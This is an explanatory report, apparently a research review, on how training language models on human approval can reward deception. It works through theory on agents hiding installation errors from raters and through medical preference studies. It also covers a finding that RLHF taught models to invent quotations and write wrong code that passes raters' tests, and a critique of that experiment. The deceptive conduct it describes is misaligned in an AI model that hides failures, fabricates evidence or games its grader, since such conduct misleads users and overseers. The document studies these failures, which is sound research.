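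In the second setting, a suspicious rater causes a different problem. The best plan is to stop after installing the driver, but the rater takes the short log as a sign that the agent hid a failure. RLHF therefore selects an open attempt to install CUDA that will probably fail, because a visible failure proves that the agent hid nothing. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. Whenever CUDA's chance of working is above zero but below one in three, stopping is best, and RLHF does not select it for any value of $p_H$.

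Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which no consistent way of voting leads to the best result. One can read it as a choice between real work, faked work and an obvious failure, where real work is the most valuable. Real work usually leaves a good record but sometimes fails visibly, while faked work leaves the same good record every time. If raters prefer the good record to the visible failure, training selects faked work because it produces that record more reliably. If they prefer the failure, training selects the obvious failure.

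### Working back from votes to true values

These failures arise because RLHF treats a rater's approval as a judgment of what the agent did, when the rater was judging what the agent seemed to have done. Developers who knew the rater's beliefs could correct for this. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early case from 2017, in which an AI system was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved because the hand seemed to hold the ball, when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew the evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp could treat their approval as approval of grasping, and still learn what the evaluators wanted.

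We can use linear algebra to work out how much this correction can recover. Put the true values of all runs in a vector $G$ and the rater's beliefs in a matrix $B$, with a row for each record and a column for each run. The product $BG$ then lists the apparent value of every record. Unlimited votes determine $BG$ up to a constant, which doesn't affect training. But if some change $G'$ satisfies $BG'=0$, the rater would vote the same way whether the true values were $G$ or $G+G'$. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of all such changes that could arise from rewards on individual states. They prove that votes determine the true values, up to the constant, exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero.

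The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely, the developer can infer only their average value, 10, from the votes. The votes are consistent with the true values, 10 for each, but also with 0 for normal logging and 20 for discarding errors. An agent trained on the second pair of values would hide its errors, even though the developer had modeled the rater's beliefs correctly.

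In a second example, the agent has installed Python and can now either install NumPy, a library for numerical work, or stop. A normal installation prints nothing when it succeeds, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped. A verbose installation prints a long log that shows it succeeded, but the user does not want the printout. Compared with stopping, a normal installation that succeeds is worth 5, a verbose one that succeeds is worth 4, and a failure, which is always visible, is worth −1. If installation works half the time, the normal option is worth 2 on average and the verbose one 1.5.

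Suppose the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that a quiet log means success. The quiet log then appears to be worth 0.5 and the normal option −0.25, so ordinary RLHF selects the verbose one. A developer who knows the rater's 10% estimate can correct for it. Votes on other runs, which the rater can identify with certainty, determine the value of stopping. The quiet log scores 0.5 above stopping, so a quiet success must be worth $0.5/0.1=5$.

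Lang and colleagues tested this correction in a small simulation, using a synthetic rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. They chose four settings, drawn from the two examples, in which ordinary RLHF selects the wrong plan. The corrected method found the best plan in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because the votes did not determine the answer. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. The simulation had only a handful of states and no language model, so it confirms the algebra but is weak evidence of how the correction would perform in practice.

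Recovery depends on whether different runs leave distinguishable evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the rater's evidence about which of two actions the agent took is wrong a third of the time, yet the votes still determine the values of both actions. When ambiguity remains, correcting for the rater's beliefs can make the result worse. In another example, with three actions, ordinary RLHF selects the best one, while a corrected method selects a worse one if it settles on the wrong set of values among those compatible with the votes.

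### How wrong the belief model can be

The NumPy calculation divides by the rater's belief, so it is very sensitive to errors when that belief is small. If the developer assumes 20% instead of the true 10%, the value of a quiet success is calculated as 2.5 instead of 5. That is less than the 4 points for a verbose success, so training still selects the verbose option despite the correction. Any assumed figure above 12.5% has this effect. If the true belief were 90%, a developer who assumed 80% would get 5.6, which is close enough to 5 for training to select the right plan.

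Lang and colleagues prove a general bound for cases without ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix is off by at most a small amount $\rho$, the error in the recovered values is at most

$$\rho\,\lVert G\rVert\,Q$$

where $Q$ depends on the true beliefs. Small enough errors therefore do little harm, but $Q$ is large when some hidden fact barely affects the rater's scores, and hidden facts of that kind are the ones this report is about.

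Nobody has a full belief matrix for a real rater. It would need an entry for every combination of record and run, and it would differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that people do not form beliefs in that much detail and suggested modeling what raters believe about a few important features instead. Lang and Forré worked out the theory for that approach.

One of their examples is an evaluator who scores computer programs on vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose, for illustration, that a valid program is worth 2 points and a vulnerability −10. The evaluator scores four programs and misses the only vulnerability among them. The scores would have been the same if a vulnerability were worth +10, so they also fit a reward that encourages insecure code.

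One more program can fix this. It is identical to the program with the missed vulnerability, except that the evaluator notices the vulnerability and scores the program −8 instead of 2. The difference gives the right penalty of −10, even though the evaluator is still wrong about the earlier program. But this works only if the developer knows that the evaluator missed the earlier vulnerability. A simple reward model that detected both vulnerabilities would treat the programs as equivalent and fit their average score, −3, which halves the penalty to −5. If the evaluator noticed only one vulnerability in ten, the penalty would shrink to −1.

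This is more practical than a full belief matrix, but it still works only if raters recognize every kind of fault at least sometimes. If no rater ever notices that sumatriptan advice lacks the heart warning, no belief model can infer the warning's value from their votes.

Lang and Forré also relax the requirement for an exact belief model. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the exact one could, and if it leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from two versions of a capable language model, one that reads the full run and one that imitates the rater's understanding. The imitator could be the model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable training checkpoint. The developer would fit a linear reward to the rater's scores using the imitator's internal representations, then apply the same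 reward to the representations of the version that reads the full run.

When the rater lacks only information, the proposal is a simple change to RLHF. The reward model is given only what the rater saw while it learns from the rater's votes, and is given the full run afterward. Lang and Forré did not test any of this. They note that a language model may imitate a person's answers without representing that person's beliefs. Their guarantee is also weaker when raters choose between answers instead of giving numerical scores, and most preference data comes from such choices.

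Work from 2026 has not removed this difficulty. Li and colleagues object that someone must specify the possible beliefs in these models by hand, which does not work for agents operating in open-ended language. They instead use a monitor that reads the whole run. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related problem in which the learning system, not the rater, lacks part of the state and must estimate it. There too, the accuracy of the learned reward depends on the accuracy of the estimated beliefs. Developers can avoid the need for a belief model by showing raters more of the run or by collecting feedback once the consequences are known.

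### Sizes, frequencies and intent

The theorem applies only when RLHF selects an agent that is worse than the best one, and it does not predict how often that happens or how much value is lost. (The covariance theorem gives the size of a change, but only with data on how a particular model's answers score.) Like Wang and Huang's proof, the theorem compares the result of training with the best possible outcome, not with the starting model, so it covers both cases where RLHF improves the model and cases where RLHF makes it worse. Suppose that the starting model always stopped after installing the driver. In the first CUDA setting, RLHF would raise its true value from 1 to 3 while teaching it to hide errors. In the second, RLHF would lower its true value from 1 to −2.5.

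When raters overestimate an action, that action may still be the best one available. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, RLHF selects the best action even though it looks better than it is. In another, RLHF selects an action that is better than it looks, but a different action would have been better.

The definition of "deceptive" refers only to the rater's errors and to apparent value, so it does not require an intention to mislead. An agent can meet it without representing the rater, just because runs with short logs earned more reward. In one example, some runs begin in a bad state that the agent did not choose, and the agent gives up a reward to take a route that leaves the rater unsure where the run began.

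*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested whether a trained model takes its grader into account by comparing two versions of a model with opposite beliefs about grading. The first believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty. The second believed that the grader rewarded honesty while leadership demanded that the task be finished. At an early checkpoint in reinforcement learning, the first version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At a late checkpoint the gap was much wider, and the second version broke the promise only 9% of the time. Results were similar on a task that tempted the model to falsify a log. This suggests that the model's honesty had come to depend more on what it expected the grader to reward, an effect the theorem does not cover.

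## Medicine: clinicians' votes compared with separate checks of the same answers

Under the covariance theorem, whether training on approval improves or worsens a property depends on whether the answers raters like tend to have more of it. Medicine has some of the best data for checking this, because clinicians have voted on thousands of chatbot answers and also scored many of the same answers for safety and accuracy. Studies that compare the votes with the scores can show where the two differ, but not how training on the votes would change a model, because they only evaluate finished models. A few experiments have trained medical models and tested them before and after, but their training signals did not come from clinicians' votes.

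### What a rating measures

In an early check on general-purpose chatbots, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers for overall quality and another to mark particular kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then had the models write in different tones and checked about 60 answers per tone themselves. With the usual tone, they found factual errors in 20.3% of answers, while crowdworkers marked errors in 4.3%. An assertive tone widened the gap to 24.6% against 2.2%, and a cautious tone narrowed it to 12.5% against 7.1%. The ratios are rough, because the samples are small and the researchers were checking their own hypothesis. But the crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, which suggests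 a confident tone makes people miss errors they could have found.

A more radical criticism is that some ratings express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One person had scored a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In that dataset, about a fifth of 683 repeated or nearly repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points. In another dataset, on harmful requests, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

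If such ratings are random, they mostly weaken the signal. Suppose raters who think about safety choose the safer of two answers 90% of the time, but half of all votes are coin flips. The safer answer then wins 70% of the votes, and the reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. Training would still favor safety, but any trait that raters judge consistently, such as length, would gain weight relative to safety.

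In the harm data, more inconsistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show which verdicts were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing those raters would produce a better reward model. They also accept that ratings are probably sound when one answer is clearly better. Their data are not medical, and a doctor comparing two treatment plans probably has more of a real preference than someone scoring a greeting.

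### Clinicians' votes and their own safety scores

The largest medical comparison is *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026). It uses data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures.

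For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had the vote and both answers' scores from the same clinician. The table shows how the chosen answer's score compared with the rejected one's. (The last two criteria have scores for about 3,800 of the comparisons.)

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
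| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues add the last two columns together. By that count, the chosen answer was no better than the rejected one in 39% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and no better on any criterion in 19.8%. They treat these votes as providing no positive safety signal and conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

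The numbers support the milder conclusion that clinicians usually voted for the safer answer when they saw a difference in safety. Nearly all of the "no better" votes are ties, and a clinician who thinks two answers are equally safe can reasonably choose the clearer one. In the comparisons where the scores differed, the chosen answer was more harmless 93% of the time and more accurate 97% of the time.

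Ties can still hide a problem. Two answers about sumatriptan might both score +1 on a five-point scale even though only one mentions heart disease. Two dangerous answers can also tie at −2, and the vote alone would not show that both were unacceptable, so there is good reason to keep the scores too.

### What else the votes reward

To find out what else influenced the votes, the researchers tried to predict them from different groups of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and close to 1 for near-perfect prediction. Harmlessness and accuracy scores gave 0.551. What they call surface features (length, clarity and completeness) gave 0.588. Whether an answer refused or escalated the case explained almost nothing (0.0002), though such answers were rare.

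This is the basis for the claim that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does, but the difference comes without a margin of error. Each group can also explain most of what the other explains, since all the features together reach only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety scores improves the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features improves it by 0.14.

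The label "surface" is also questionable. Clinicians scored clarity and completeness, and both matter in medicine. The sumatriptan answer is unsafe because it is incomplete, and most of the potentially severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions. A clinician who prefers the more complete answer may well be choosing the safer one. Of the three features, only length is clearly superficial, and the analysis doesn't separate it from the other two.

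The surface group's share of the combined fit was largest in urology, at 66%, compared with 58% in surgery and 54% in internal medicine. The same objection applies here, because the urology figure could mean either that urologists are more easily impressed by presentation or that the answers they compared differed more in completeness than in harmlessness.

Evidence on length from a similar platform is mixed. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 votes in *MedArena* from licensed clinicians who asked their own questions. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, but length had no clear effect once the analysis accounted for formatting and which model had written the answer. Clinicians were still more likely to prefer answers with bold text and less likely to prefer those with bulleted lists. Adjusting for style changed the order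 of the top models but left the overall ranking much the same.

Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of these votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. One clinician noticed that a model had cited a reference that doesn't exist, and another identified a structure in a microscope image that both models had got wrong. The other clinicians may also have considered accuracy, but they had no reason to mention it if they found both answers accurate.

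More worryingly, clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers, although a typical pair ran to more than 8,000 characters, or roughly 1,300 words. Some may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, but many must have skimmed them. Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong answers could win too often on MedArena. The platform collects no safety scores, so its data can't show how often this happens.

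### Errors that escape both the vote and the score

A more basic limitation of the MOOVE comparison is that the same clinician casts the vote and scores the answers for safety. If that clinician doesn't know that an answer recommends an outdated dose, the mistake will affect neither the vote nor the score. The study therefore tests whether clinicians vote for answers they judge to be safer. Detecting the errors they miss would require independent gold labels.

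When the same clinician votes and scores, the two probably agree more than they should. In part of their experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question. Their overall impression of an answer had affected their judgment of its facts. A clinician who has decided that answer A is better may likewise give it a higher safety score, which would inflate the 93% and 97% above.

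Clinicians miss errors in chatbot answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions, with 16 questions each. The invitation did not mention that the model's answer or its citations would be wrong on some questions. The physicians were more accurate with the model's help, but they also relied on it when they should not have. Medical training evidently makes the sumatriptan omission easier to notice, but a doctor's quick judgment is still not reliable enough to use as a gold label.

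Clinicians also disagree with each other. On MOOVE, raters agreed less on accuracy than on harmlessness, even though accuracy sounds more objective. Some of the disagreement may reflect different national guidelines or incomplete case descriptions, so a second clinician's score would be a more independent check but would not be conclusive.

### Why the model rankings add little

Elhassan and colleagues also compare whole models, but this evidence is weaker because the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is close to zero across the 12 models with published figures. The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, had the highest rate of harmlessness failures in the table, at 18.0%. The researchers contrast it with a "more conservative" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed 7.2% of the time but was the second most preferred. DeepSeek-Chat, the third most preferred, had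 the lowest failure rate (5.0%), while GPT-4o, the least preferred, failed 15.7% of the time.

The models did not all answer the same questions, so a correlation near zero is less troubling than it would otherwise be. Five of them also interpreted electrocardiograms, a task on which 89.9% of answers had a clinically meaningful failure, and those five have the highest rates of accuracy failure in the table. A model could therefore look unsafe because clinicians gave it harder tasks. The pairwise results avoid this problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

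The paper's breakdown by length is hard to use for another reason. Its harmlessness failure rates, 23% for short answers and 50% for long ones, are both higher than any single model's rate in the main table, so the two analyses must count failures differently or cover different answers. If the length figures were reliable, they would be alarming, because longer answers tend to win.

### What tuning on these votes might do

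Nobody in the MOOVE study trained a model on the votes, but the covariance theorem gives some idea of what would happen. Clinicians chose the answer they considered safer far more often than the one they considered less safe. A reward model fitted to their votes should therefore give higher rewards, on average, to answers that clinicians consider safer, and mild tuning on those rewards should make a model's answers safer as far as clinicians can tell.

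This effect could be weaker if a developer collected votes on pairs of answers from a single starting model. The votes here compared different models, whose answers usually vary more than two answers from the same model. With a single model, more pairs would probably tie on safety, so clarity and length would decide more of the votes. Strong optimization could also weaken the effect by favoring rare answers that score very highly for presentation, as in the constructed cases where mild tuning reduced a flaw and stronger tuning increased it.

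Researchers can't make such a prediction from the votes for errors that clinicians don't notice. To find out whether these errors are more or less common in the answers clinicians prefer, they would need expert checks of many answers from the same starting model, along with votes on those answers.

### A model trained for accuracy that clinicians liked less

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, reversed the usual arrangement by training for accuracy and then measuring approval. They used 8,201 patient records from one Chinese hospital. To make their starting model, they trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model to imitate the hospital's decisions along with model-written explanations, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

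They then trained a copy with reinforcement learning. The method, GRPO, has the model write several answers for each case and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended on how well the answer matched the hospital's record on four points: the type of infertility, the treatment, the drug protocol for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting hormone dose. It gave no credit for the explanation.

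Specialists reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer. For each case, they chose among the supervised model's answer, the accuracy-trained model's answer and the hospital's original plan.

| | Supervised model | Accuracy-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on three main decisions | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Chosen as the best answer | 51.2% | 26.2% |
| Reasoning, out of 5 | 4.17 | 4.08 |
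| Feasibility of the treatment plan, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Rated as containing hallucinations | 18.6% | 15.0% |

The hospital's original plan won the remaining 22.7%. Apart from the votes, the differences between the models are small, which weakens the reading that specialists preferred the model that made more things up. The gaps in reasoning and feasibility are statistically significant but are only 0.22 and 0.25 standard deviations. The hallucination gap is 3.6 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues report no significance test for it. The gain in accuracy is less than half a point. The votes make the models look more different than the ratings do because a vote records which answer won but not by how much.

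The accuracy measure is also open to doubt because it rewards agreement with one hospital's decisions, and the specialists liked that hospital's plans least of the three options. Several drug protocols can suit the same patient, so the reward sometimes penalized reasonable alternatives. The accuracy-trained model also did worse on ICSI, a treatment in which a doctor injects a single sperm into an egg. Its F1 score for ICSI, which combines missed cases with false alarms, fell from 0.721 to 0.687. Some specialists may have preferred the supervised model because its plan was better.

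Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning got worse because it wasn't rewarded. That would fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask argument, with clear explanation as the unmeasured task. If this interpretation is right, rewarding correct answers also has a drawback, because doctors need the explanation to catch wrong answers. The experiment didn't reward approval, so it isn't evidence that doing so makes medical advice less accurate.

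### Preference tuning on medical text

The same researchers also trained a copy of the supervised model with DPO, and it did much worse on one task, initial diagnosis. The share of answers with at least one correct initial diagnosis fell from 87.5% to 41.3%, and the share with every diagnosis correct fell from 16.1% to 4.6%. Average accuracy on the three main decisions barely changed, from 76.7% to 76.0%, so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed the decline.

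Raters' preferences didn't cause the damage, since the preferred answer in each training pair came from the hospital's record and the rejected one from the supervised model itself. The 1,678 cases included 300 in which the supervised model had chosen the right treatment and drug protocol, so DPO trained the model away from some answers that were largely correct. Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to the long explanations, which were often nearly identical in the two answers and gave little signal about what made one better. The result still shows that preference tuning can badly damage a medical skill while other measures stay level.

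*Empathy by Design* (Umucu, Solis and colleagues, 2025) had more encouraging results but also relied on artificial preferences. It used DPO to make three small open models more suitable for people caring for relatives with dementia. A language model wrote both answers to each of 1,000 training questions, and was told to make both accurate. It was told to make the preferred answer friendly and simple, recommend no medication and stop at 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). The rejected answer had to be cold and technical, prescribe medication and use up to 200 tokens.

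After training, all three models scored higher on every factual measure. Llama 3.1, for example, rose from 0.730 to 0.782 on correctness, as scored by another language model. Empathy scores also rose. If these results hold, a model can become kinder without becoming less accurate, but other experiments, discussed later, found more medical errors after training for warmth.

The evidence for the gains is thin, however. Automatic measures produced all the scores, and no clinician or caregiver judged the answers. For two of the three models, the published correctness and empathy scores agree to within 0.001 both before and after training. That could be a copying error, or the judging model may not have distinguished empathy from correctness. Llama's empathy score also rises from 0.71 to 0.83 in the paper's text, but from 0.696 to 0.725 in its table.

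A separate classifier that checks whether a reference text supports an answer also gave higher scores, so the evidence for the factual gains doesn't come only from the judging model. But shorter answers may explain part of the improvement, because an answer that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the reference. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that their cautious answers tended to be shorter and had fewer factual errors.

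A shorter answer can be worse if it leaves out an important warning. One of the measures penalized omissions, and scores on it rose slightly for two models and considerably for the third. But it compared the answers with model-written references, so it could detect a missing warning only if the reference included it. The training instructions also treat any recommendation of medication as a fault. That may be sensible for a chatbot serving caregivers, but it means the model learned to avoid some of the questions on which a mistake would be most dangerous.

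### Trials with patient outcomes

The most convincing gold label for medical advice would be patient outcomes, which a trial in Kenya measured for an AI tool that assists clinicians. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of the tool covering 39,849 visits, the tool reviews the clinician's entries in the medical record at key points, such as diagnosis and treatment, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal requires the clinician to review the decision.

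In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the record system with or without AI assistance. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and experts determined whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. According to ReachMD, a medical education outlet, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with AI assistance and 2.0% without it, not a significant difference. Documentation and treatment planning improved.

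The trial may have found better decisions but no change in outcomes because it was too small. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the experts who judged the decisions valued the wrong things. Failure rates were so low that the trial recorded only about 200 treatment failures. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks whatever the advice, so even a real improvement in decisions would change few outcomes.

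The trial also compared care with and without an AI tool, so it can't show how preference tuning affected the tool's model. A trial of the same model with and without preference tuning could show this, but it might need even more patients, because the two versions would probably differ less than AI assistance differs from none. Although experts disagree, their reviews of individual answers are a more practical gold label for comparing the two versions.

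## A training experiment in which raters were misled, and the attempt to repeat it

Unlike the medical researchers, Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval and then compared the models' answers with gold labels. They used reading questions and programming problems, and paid people to judge the answers before and after RLHF. The raters accepted far more wrong answers after RLHF, although the models had become hardly any better at the tasks. Wen and colleagues concluded that standard RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reported faults in the training code that put this conclusion in doubt.

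### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a benchmark of passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The answer treated as correct came from three to five people who had no time limit. The programming problems come from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

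Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers used a version of Llama 2 trained on 531 examples to give an answer and an argument. For programming, they used a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained on 2,148 solved problems. They then applied reinforcement learning with two rewards for reading and one for programming.

The task-specific reading reward came from a reward model that imitated human verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions. Those verdicts came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which withheld the passage from its judges to put them in the position of non-experts. The general reading reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

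The researchers had no large set of human judgments of programs, so they simulated a rater. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because people in the pilot study had written so few tests. This rule agreed with real raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), and better than the gold label agreed with them (0.49). The rule imitates a hurried programmer fairly well, but the researchers did not train a reward model on human votes to produce it.

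For the evaluation, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then used a trial round to remove those who were inaccurate, careless or cheating. This left 35 freelancers for reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for programming. A reading rater had three minutes with the question, the passage and the model's answer, enough time to read perhaps a fifth of the passage. A programming rater had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own. Raters did not know which model produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They gave their confidence that the answer was right in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

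### More approval and worse judgment

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rater approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rater false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both the starting model and the tuned model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the tuned model failing on different questions. Each comparison had about 100 such questions, which is enough to establish a rise but leaves its size uncertain by ten percentage points or more.

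The table also lets us estimate how much of the additional approval went to wrong answers. Let $w$ be the change in the share of all answers that are wrong and approved, and $c$ the change in the share that are right and approved. Raters err by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, so if correctness stays constant, approval changes by $w+c$ and the error rate by $w-c$. For programming, $w$ is then about 14 points and $c$ is about zero. For reading with the general reward, $w$ is 8.4 and $c$ is 1.0. In both cases, nearly all of the additional approval went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, $w$ is 10.8 and $c$ is −4.8, so raters also approved fewer right answers than before.

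With that reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than chance. Before RLHF they had done only slightly better than chance, which is unsurprising given that they had three minutes to judge a text that takes fifteen minutes to read.

Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so the averages do not reflect only a few gullible raters. The programming result is statistically borderline (p = 0.049) because only ten people took part. Raters worked at least as hard with the tuned models. In reading they used the full three minutes for both models, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

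The raters were also more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know they can't rule out every bug in ten minutes.

### How wrong answers won approval

The starting model already made up evidence in its reading answers, but much of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters noticed. The tuned model's made-up evidence was more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models chose the wrong option, that publishers would receive more money. The starting model gave general reasoning for this choice, while the tuned model gave what looked like quotations about economic research, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion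 a year to the British economy. The rater agreed with the tuned model's answer and cited the statistics as a reason. Even if the figure were accurate, a gain to the national economy wouldn't show that publishers earn more.

The tuned model also contradicted itself less. In one case the starting model argued at length for option A and then defended B, which showed the rater that something was wrong. The tuned model defended the same wrong answer throughout. In another case the tuned model quoted selected lines from a science fiction story to argue that some characters were aliens, though they were robots. Selective quotation is harder to catch than invented quotation, because a rater who looks up the lines will find them in the passage.

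In programming, a rater usually wrote three to five tests. The tuned model's wrong programs often passed all of them, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The tuned model's program was sometimes worse than the starting model's. On one problem, it passed 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.1% for the starting model's program. A rater rejected the starting model's program after noticing a missing condition in its clearly organized code. The tuned model's logic was so tangled that the rater relied on three tests instead, and the program passed all three.

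This was part of a pattern. The tuned model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made them harder to read. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. In a problem about a cinema clerk giving change, the starting model's program looked at the two previous customers without checking that there were two. Programmers know this kind of error well, and the rater spotted it. The tuned model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious fault and passed all five of the rater's tests. (Classifiers that read the tuned model's internal activations were not much better than chance at detecting its wrong programs.)

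The decline in readability is puzzling because the programming reward depended only on two test results. Under the covariance theorem, unreadable code could still become more common if it passed those tests more often. For example, a program that handles simple inputs as special cases may pass easy tests while being messy and wrong. Another possible cause is a limit on program length in the training code.

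### Training on the gold label instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models with the gold label as the reward, which gave credit only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved on both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards.

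This control comes close to a clean test of cause, because it shows that the reinforcement learning worked and that the models could have improved at the tasks. Without it, flat correctness would mean little. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model became no more accurate when trained to satisfy an AI judge, but gained 5.4 percentage points when rewarded for correct answers instead. A 0.5-billion-parameter model showed no clear gain with either reward in 150 training steps, so its flat accuracy was not specific to the judge.

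In the reading task, training on the gold label taught the model to choose the right option but not to explain it, and raters often answered that they were unsure. Liu and colleagues' infertility model, which also was not rewarded for its explanations, lost votes from specialists in a similar way. In the programming task, where the program was the whole answer, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

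### What the training code left out

Chandna and colleagues had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback. They began by repeating the reading run with the general reward and got the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also noticed that their tuned models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published with their code already answered B in 88.5% of cases, which they had not known.

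Looking for the cause, Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was necessary because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but the code's limit was less than an eighth of the model's. They then had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages. It judged that the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

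The reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. In most cases, then, the language model could not find the answer and the reward model could not check it. The best available strategy was to guess and argue well, and inventing a quotation to support the guess carried no penalty.

The constant answers also change how to interpret the flat accuracy. With two options, a model that always chooses B is right about half the time, and accuracy with the general reward was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after. The starting model therefore had almost no reading ability to lose on this task, and the experiment shows RLHF making it better at defending its guesses rather than eroding that ability.

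Wen and colleagues described their pipeline as standard and did not mention the truncation in the paper. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, even though the language model received part of the passage. A reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

The training code for the programming task had milder problems. It cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which removed text from about a third of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs may have pushed the model toward dense code, since a program that exceeded the limit would fail. This could explain some of the loss of readability even if the raters' weaknesses had no effect. But they did not retrain the programming model, and in the forum version of the critique they say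 they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

### The corrected run

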